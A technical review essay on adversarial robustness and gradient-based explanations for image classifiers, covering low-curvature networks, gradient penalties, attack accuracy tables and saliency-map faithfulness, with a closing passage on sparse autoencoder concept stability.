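This upper limit shows that a small gradient and low curvature are together *sufficient* to keep the loss from changing much. It does not show that low curvature is "necessary" for robustness, as Srinivas and colleagues' heading for the result says. The sine wave is a counterexample to strict necessity. Adding it to the loss of a robust network makes the curvature enormous but changes the loss by at most 0.001, so almost every attack that failed before would still fail. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*,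 had stated similar conditions as sufficient: the loss should be well below the level at which the network makes a mistake, its gradient should be small, and a straight-line approximation should be accurate nearby.

The argument in the 2022 paper does support the weaker claim that a small gradient at the image is not enough for robustness. The loss can be flat at the image and steep a short distance away. An attack that follows the gradient may then fail even though an adversarial example exists, a problem known as gradient masking. A Hessian of zero at the image isn't enough either. The logits of a ReLU network are made of linear pieces, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and they bend only where the pieces meet.

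Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues came closer to showing necessity, under the assumption that the loss is quadratic around the image. They considered two classes and asked for the smallest change $r^*$ that causes a mistake. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise, $g$ the gradient, $\nu$ the strongest upward curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) and $u$ the direction of that curvature. Along a line with starting slope $s$ and curvature $\nu$, the loss rises by $c$ after a distance of

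$$t(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c} - s}{\nu}$$

The length of $r^*$ is at least $t(\|g\|)$ and at most $t(|g^\top u|)$.

Both limits fall as $\nu$ rises, if everything else stays the same. For example, if $\|g\| = 1$, $c = 1$ and $|g^\top u| = 0.5$, the smallest successful change has a length between 1 and 2 with almost no curvature, and between 0.39 and 0.44 at $\nu = 8$.

The upper limit, which Proposition 2 lacks, means that high curvature guarantees an adversarial example nearby. The sine wave does not contradict this, because a rapid ripple is not roughly quadratic over the distances that matter. Curvature harms robustness when it persists over the distance an attacker can move the input. For a similar reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature over a finite step rather than at a single point.

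### Accuracy under attack

Srinivas and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-100 networks mainly with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the loss while keeping the total change within a chosen radius. They describe PGD as relatively weak in their appendix, so they added two other attacks. APGD-t is a stronger gradient-based attack that pushes the network toward particular wrong classes, and Square uses only the network's outputs. They do not state a radius for these two, so the last two columns are not comparable with the PGD columns.

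| Network | PGD, radius 0.05 | PGD, radius 0.1 | PGD, radius 0.2 | APGD-t | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 22.1% | 52.9% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 60.9% | 38.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% | 53.8% |
| LCNN | 61.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% | 23.7% | 52.2% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 71.9% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 50.3% | 64.7% |
| CURE | 71.4% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 50.1% | 63.5% |
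| LCNN with gradient-norm regularisation | 72.7% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 52.5% | 64.7% |
| Adversarial training | 72.8% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 55.2% | 66.9% |

Most of the gain in adversarial robustness comes from the gradient penalty. At radius 0.2, the penalty adds 22 percentage points to the standard network's accuracy, while the LCNN design adds less than 2 on its own and about 5 on top of the penalty. The LCNN design doesn't improve accuracy against the Square attack.

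Low curvature alone improves adversarial robustness surprisingly little, even though the LCNN has a quarter of the standard network's curvature. Putting the average gradients and curvatures into the quadratic version of Proposition 2 at radius 0.05 limits the change in the loss to about 7.6 for the standard network and 3.0 for the LCNN, yet their adversarial accuracies differ by only about one point. Both limits are large enough to allow a mistake on most images, so reducing the limit from 7.6 to 3.0 need not improve accuracy much.

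Once the gradient is small, curvature matters more over longer distances, as the theory predicts. Combining low curvature with the gradient penalty beats the penalty alone by 0.8 points at radius 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2.

The table also suggests that CURE's robustness may owe more to smaller gradients than its designers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, thought. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 (out of 255) per pixel value, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. They attributed this robustness to reduced curvature. But in the 2022 experiments, CURE also halved the size of the gradient, to the same value as gradient-norm regularisation, and the two methods did about equally well under attack. Softplus with weight decay had much lower curvature than CURE but an almost normal gradient, and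 it gave almost no protection.

### "On par" with adversarial training

Srinivas and colleagues describe the combined method as on par with adversarial training. It trails by 2.3 points at radius 0.2 and by 2.7 against APGD-t, which is close for a method that never trains on attacked images. But the attacks are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.2 spread evenly over a CIFAR image moves each value by less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The adversarial training was also light, with three attack steps and a radius of 0.1, so the tests at 0.2 used twice the training radius. Training with a larger radius would probably have widened adversarial training's lead there, perhaps at some loss of ordinary accuracy.

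In the main experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.3 points, about as much as accuracy varied between runs. Adding adversarial training to the combined method raised accuracy against APGD-t to 59.2%. CURE with a gradient penalty reached 60.8%, the highest result, but it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, 74.2%.

Finlay and Oberman found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10 with larger changes to the images. Their network with the stronger gradient penalty classified 41.3% of images correctly when each pixel value could change by up to 8 levels. An adversarially trained network classified 46.1% correctly and was also more accurate on unaltered images. Training took about 5 hours with the penalty and about 11 hours with adversarial training. They estimated the penalty by comparing the loss at an image with the loss a short step along the gradient. The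 error in this estimate depends on how much the loss curves, so the penalty also indirectly discouraged curvature.

### Smooth activations and larger networks

A later study, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), suggests another reason to avoid ReLU. It applied gradient-norm regularisation to a Swin image transformer on ImageNet and tested the network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes APGD-t and Square. When each pixel value could change by up to 4 intensity levels, the network classified 51.6% of images correctly, against 56.1% for three-step adversarial training. At 1 level, the gap narrowed to 0.4 percentage points. Gradient-norm regularisation gave slightly higher ordinary accuracy than adversarial training (77.8% against 77.2%) and took 63% of the training time.

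Earlier attempts on ImageNet had been much less successful, and the researchers suspected that the activation function was the cause. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative, either GeLU or SiLU, and trained each version both ways. The attacks could again change each pixel value by up to 4 steps.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: ordinary accuracy | Gradient penalty: under attack | Adversarial training: ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training: under attack |
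|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Networks trained with the gradient penalty performed very poorly with ReLU, but with a smooth activation they came within three points of adversarial training. The choice of activation barely affected adversarial training. Reducing a gradient penalty requires computing how the gradient changes with the weights, and in a ReLU network the gradient jumps abruptly. ReLU does not always fail, however. Finlay and Oberman used ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with their shortcut, and the gradient-regularised network of Srinivas and colleagues used a softplus close to ReLU. The problem may arise only when the penalty is strong. Still, smooth activations may improve robustness partly by making the gradient penalty trainable, as well as by lowering curvature.

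Adversarial training is still the most robust approach against large input changes. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) presents a method that estimates a network's most sensitive directions without searching for them. It takes about as much compute as 2.8 attack steps, but is substantially less robust to such changes than multi-step adversarial training. Other methods add a penalty to adversarial training. One of these, NuAT, which *SORA* (2026) describes, uses a quick one-step attack and penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the original and attacked images.

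Penalties also suit tasks where adversarial training is harder to apply. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) lists both penalties and adversarial training among the defences for models that rate image quality. An attack can change the image's true quality, so adversarial training must also adjust the target score. A gradient penalty avoids this because it needs only the original images and their scores.

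Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the gradient's direction matters, as well as its size. In their robust networks, the gradient was largest along an image's edges, while in an ordinary network it tended to be larger in flat regions. They trained another Swin transformer with a penalty that pushed the gradient of a class score towards the image's edges without limiting its size. It classified 35.0% of images correctly under the 4-step attack, compared with 0% for ordinary training. They took this as evidence that image-like gradients help cause robustness and are not just a by-product of it.

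The penalty acts on logit gradients, so training could have partly satisfied it by adding the same function to every logit, without changing the classifier's predictions. But the gain in robustness means the classifier did change. The penalty may still have made the gradients smaller or steadier indirectly. Similar penalties on the loss gradient did not give good results.

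## Whether stable gradients are also faithful explanations

The 2022 paper did not test whether the gradients of low-curvature networks mark the pixels those networks rely on. The best argument for expecting that they do builds on another paper Srinivas co-wrote the same year, which treats explanations as approximations of the network.

### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular explanation methods do the same basic job. Each one replaces the network near an image $x$ with a linear function $g$ and reports the weights of that function:

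$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the image and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $g$ and the network $f$. The methods differ in which changes they use and how they measure the mismatch. SmoothGrad adds noise and matches the slopes of $g$ and $f$, and the plain gradient does the same with vanishingly small noise. Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies of the image. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion switch off parts of the image and match the outputs.

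On this view, an explanation is faithful if its linear function predicts the network well over the chosen set of changes. Han and colleagues proved that no explanation of a nonlinear network can do this for every set of changes. Even if it works well on one set, there is another on which its worst error is at least the distance between the network and the closest linear function. For a linear network that distance is zero, so one explanation can be right for all changes.

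This is where low curvature could help. For a short step $\epsilon$ of length $r$, the error of the gradient's prediction is roughly limited by

$$\frac{|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\epsilon|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_f\,r^2$$

The 2022 paper prints $r$ instead of $r^2$, which would be correct if the left side were also divided by $r$. The left side would then be the ratio of the error to the largest change the gradient could predict for a step of that length. To keep this ratio below 10%, the step must be shorter than $0.2/C_f$. With the average curvatures measured on CIFAR-100, this limit is 0.0007 for the standard network, 0.003 for the LCNN and 0.008 for the LCNN with gradient-norm regularisation.

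So the gradient approximates the network well over a region about ten times wider, but still a tiny one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.008 changes a single colour value by two of its 255 levels. Painting a quarter of a CIFAR image grey, with a typical change of 0.25 per value, is a step of about 7. The 0.008 limit applies to the worst direction, and the approximation may hold over larger steps in others. But the measured curvatures are far too high to guarantee that a gradient predicts the effect of removing the background.

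A steady gradient also gives some information about how the model behaves on nearby images. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that an explanation of a single prediction gives no tangible information about a complex model unless we also know, for example, that the model is simple or robust, or that the explanation is locally stable. The gradient at one image is compatible with almost any behaviour at another, but a limit on curvature rules out most of that behaviour, at least for nearby images.

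### Smoothing the network or smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad steadies the maps without retraining, but the maps then describe an averaged version of the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this discrepancy in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They defined the explanation gap as the squared distance between the network's gradients and those of the smoother stand-in that an explanation method implicitly uses. Because the stand-in is usually unavailable, they estimated the gap as the difference in graininess, measured by average spatial frequency, between the plain gradient map and the explanation.

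They trained plain convolutional networks on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with softplus at $\beta = 0.9$. The figures are multiplied by 10,000.

| Explanation | ReLU: graininess | ReLU: gap | Softplus: graininess | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The softplus network's plain gradient is less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and SmoothGrad changes it very little. This supports the LCNN approach of simplifying the network before explaining it. However, the zeros in the table are true by definition, because the plain gradient has no stand-in, and they refer to two different networks. The softplus gradient is exact for the softplus network, but it would not explain an already deployed ReLU network. Since very different maps can be equally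 grainy, a small gap does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested stability and faithfulness separately. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked pixels in each explanation and scored how quickly accuracy fell, with higher scores for faster falls.

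Adversarial training made the maps steadier under noise, and blurring made them steadier still, but the plain gradient's faithfulness hardly changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the scores were 0.22 for ordinary training, 0.21 for adversarial training and 0.23 with blurring. On CIFAR-10 they were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24. Blurring helped more on Imagenette, where it raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19. Comparisons between networks are rough because the score also depends on how robust each network is to missing pixels.

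Bhusal and colleagues then showed maps for the clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 with blurring. Trust rose by about half while measured faithfulness stayed almost the same. One complaint about the ordinary maps was that they were "too noisy", a judgement about appearance.

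Stability also depends on what the change in the explanation is compared with. When Bhusal and colleagues compared it with the change in the logits, adversarial training made stability slightly worse on all three datasets. This may be partly arithmetic, since a robust network's logits change less, which makes the same change in the explanation larger relative to them.

### Faithful to the network, wrong about the task

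If a network relies on the wrong feature, a faithful explanation should show that feature. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) put a small, barely visible patch of noise on every chest X-ray labelled normal and trained a network to detect pneumonia. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so the network was using the patch and ignoring the lungs. An explanation that highlighted the lungs would have been false, although it would have looked sensible to a doctor.

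Low curvature does not prevent this. A linear classifier has no curvature at all and can still put all its weight on the patch.

To define a correct explanation, Bhalla and colleagues divided each image into signal and distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that contains all the image's information about the label, and the distractor is the remaining pixels, which contain none. The division depends on the dataset. If camels always stand on sand in a dataset, the sand is part of the signal, and in the X-ray experiment the signal is the patch.

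They compared explanations with the known signal in the X-rays and in a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with smaller digits and noise added as distractors. Each method marked as many pixels as the signal contained. The score is the number of pixels in both the marked region and the signal, divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Explanation | Digits | Chest X-rays |
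|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |

The plain gradient almost completely missed the patch, which was the only thing the network used. It may still have correctly described how the network responds to small changes. A network that looks for faint noise could react to a little noise anywhere in the image, which would spread the gradient over all of it. Such a gradient would describe the network's sensitivity, but it would not show that the patch decided the diagnosis. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, also scored low, so averaging does not fix the problem. Bhalla and colleagues did not test low-curvature networks.

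### Adapting the network to the test

Their own method, DiET (Distractor Erasure Tuning), adapts a network so that erasing irrelevant pixels does not change its predictions. Many explanations depend on erasing pixels, but the erasure itself may affect the prediction. For example, a grey rectangle in the sky can change a prediction even if the sky was irrelevant, because the training images contained no grey rectangles.

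The method alternates between two steps. First it looks for a small mask for each image, such that replacing everything outside the mask with a uniform colour barely changes the network's output. Then it fine-tunes the network so that its outputs on masked and full images agree and stay close to the original network's outputs. The masks start with every pixel included and shrink over several rounds. Bhalla and colleagues proved that this kind of mask recovers the signal if the network is the best possible classifier and is suitably robust to erasure, and if the signal has no redundant parts.

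The adapted networks made the same predictions as the originals on at least 99.5% of full images in all three datasets, the third being a set of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour. Given only the masked images, they still matched the original predictions at least 97.5% of the time.

In another test, the researchers trained networks whose gradients pointed to the top left corner of every picture, without losing accuracy. The plain gradient's overlap with the digits fell to 0.002, and FullGrad's overlap with the X-ray patch fell from 0.528 to 0.004. DiET scored 0.454 on the digits, almost as before, and 0.631 on the X-rays.

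The two networks may make the same predictions for different reasons, though. DiET explains the adapted network, which has learned to ignore the pixels outside the mask, but the original may have relied on them to some extent. The swapped patches settle the question in the X-ray case, but there is no such check for an ordinary photograph. DiET also needs the training data and full access to the network, although in a small test with digits, fine-tuning on 1,500 unlabelled images worked nearly as well as using the full training set.

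Bhalla and colleagues went further and argued that an explanation is unfaithful whenever it highlights pixels that carry no information about the label, because a network cannot use such pixels to predict the label. That is true of a perfect classifier, but a real network can respond to meaningless pixels because it has learned accidental patterns from its training data. An explanation that left out those pixels would be less faithful. Agreement with the signal is therefore a good test of faithfulness only if the network uses the signal, as the X-ray network clearly did.

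### Why robust networks have image-like gradients

Robust training seems to bring networks closer to using the signal. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) credit Tsipras and colleagues with noticing in 2019 that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect in networks trained to give steady answers under random noise. Shah and colleagues reported in 2021 that robust networks' gradients highlight informative regions and leave out distractors. Conversely, Ganz and colleagues showed in 2023 that training gradients to be perceptually aligned makes a network more robust. The edge-alignment experiments with Swin are consistent with these findings.

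To explain the effect, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju pictured realistic images as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, that occupies only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of an animal's head, keep it on this surface, but most changes, such as random static, move it off. A network is off-manifold robust if these off-surface changes affect it relatively little.

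Their first theorem says that off-manifold robustness and image-like gradients are the same thing when the noise is small. Let $u$ be random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of it that leaves the surface. For a tiny step, the output changes by $\nabla f \cdot u$. Averaging the squares gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u)-f(x))^2} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

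where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that points away from the surface. If the ratio is small, the gradient lies mostly along the surface and looks like a realistic change to an image. For larger noise, the result depends on how sharply the surface bends. It also depends on how well the gradient predicts the network, so low curvature should extend its range.

The second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of each label for every image. By Bayes' rule, with equally common classes,

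$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

Every gradient on the right-hand side has the same value at the distractor pixels, because the distractor looks the same for all classes. The probabilities sum to one, so these terms cancel, just as the arbitrary function $g$ cancels in the loss gradient, and the remaining gradient lies on the signal.

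The proof needs the distractor to be uninformative even when the signal is known, but the 2023 definition does not quite require this. Suppose the label depends on whether two pixels match. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the label, so one of them could count as a distractor even though the best classifier needs both. The definition used for DiET avoids this problem by requiring the signal to be sufficient on its own.

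Robust training produces such gradients even though the usual penalties treat all directions alike. The squared length of a gradient is the sum of its squared parts along the data manifold and away from it. A classifier needs the part along the manifold to tell real images apart, so shrinking that part eventually reduces accuracy on real images, while shrinking the off-manifold part does not. A penalty on gradient size should therefore remove the off-manifold part first. This would help explain why the gradient-regularised network unexpectedly generated the most recognisable images in the 2021 experiment on implicit density models.

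### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju tested this mainly on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 networks trained to many different levels of robustness. They estimated the surface with an auto-encoder, a network that compressed each image to 128 numbers and reconstructed it. This gave them 128 on-manifold directions at each image. They added random noise either along these directions or at right angles to them and measured the change in the ResNet's output.

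They judged how image-like a gradient was by comparing it with the score of a diffusion model, an image generator. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the responses they produce in a trained vision network and agrees well with human judgement. As robust training became stronger, the networks passed through three regimes.

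| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | high, slowly falling | steady | high | low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned | low | nearly unchanged | high | highest |
| Excessive | low | falling | falling steeply | falling |

The pattern was the same for gradient-norm regularisation, adversarial training and training on noisy images. On a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, similarity to the score also rose and then fell as adversarial training got stronger. More robustness therefore does not always improve explanations.

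A separate experiment used MNIST digits with a letter "A" placed above or below each digit as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This is the most direct evidence that robust networks respond mainly to the signal, though the task is very simple.

The CIFAR-10 evidence is less direct than it looks. The comparison used changes of equal length, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and off-manifold directions outnumber on-manifold ones 23 to 1. A network can therefore be less sensitive in each off-manifold direction and still have most of its gradient off the manifold. The score also covers whole images, including backgrounds, although in theory an ideal classifier's gradient should leave out the distractor. Finally, the researchers used logit gradients,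 summed over all classes on CIFAR-10. An arbitrary function added to every logit does not cancel in that sum, so the similarity measure alone cannot show that a gradient is faithful.

They acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that the score is only a stand-in for the ideal gradient. They also noted that some tasks have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST, for example, the whole digit matters, and with many varied classes, even the background can hint at the label. In these cases the ideal gradient covers the entire image.

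### Does low curvature have the same effect?

The closest thing to a test is in the supplement, which gives results for networks trained with a smoothness penalty based on the squared change in the output when noise is added to an image. As the penalty gets stronger, the results follow the same pattern, with gradients that are unclear at first, then image-like, then poor when the penalty is excessive. But for small noise, this penalty is almost the same as a penalty on gradient size, so a steep linear function would incur a large penalty despite having no curvature.

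The argument for gradient penalties does not apply to curvature. A linear classifier has no curvature, but if it starts with random weights and trains without weight decay, much of its gradient describes the effect of changes that never occur in real images. Gradient descent never changes the weights in directions in which the training images do not vary, so the random initial weights in those directions stay in the gradient. Weight decay or a gradient penalty would remove them. LCNNs with gradient-norm regularisation may therefore have image-like gradients mostly because of the gradient penalty.

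*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* treats adversarial training and smooth activations as different ways to control curvature. Grouping them makes sense for stability, because all such methods can improve it. Their differences matter for perceptual alignment and faithfulness, because only some of these methods push the network to ignore unrealistic changes.

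### Unstable concepts in language models

Srinivas has since studied a similar problem in sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activations into concepts that people can name. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small changes to a text can greatly alter the reported concepts while the model's activations still reflect the text's general subject. Replacing one word with a synonym was enough to reduce the overlap between the old and new concepts by about 30%. Srinivas says the changes leave the model's behaviour unaffected, although the paper mainly checked its activations. The unstable saliency maps that Ghorbani and colleagues studied accurately reflected an unstable network. In this case the model's representation of the subject barely changed, so the instability is more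 likely to be a fault in the explanation.
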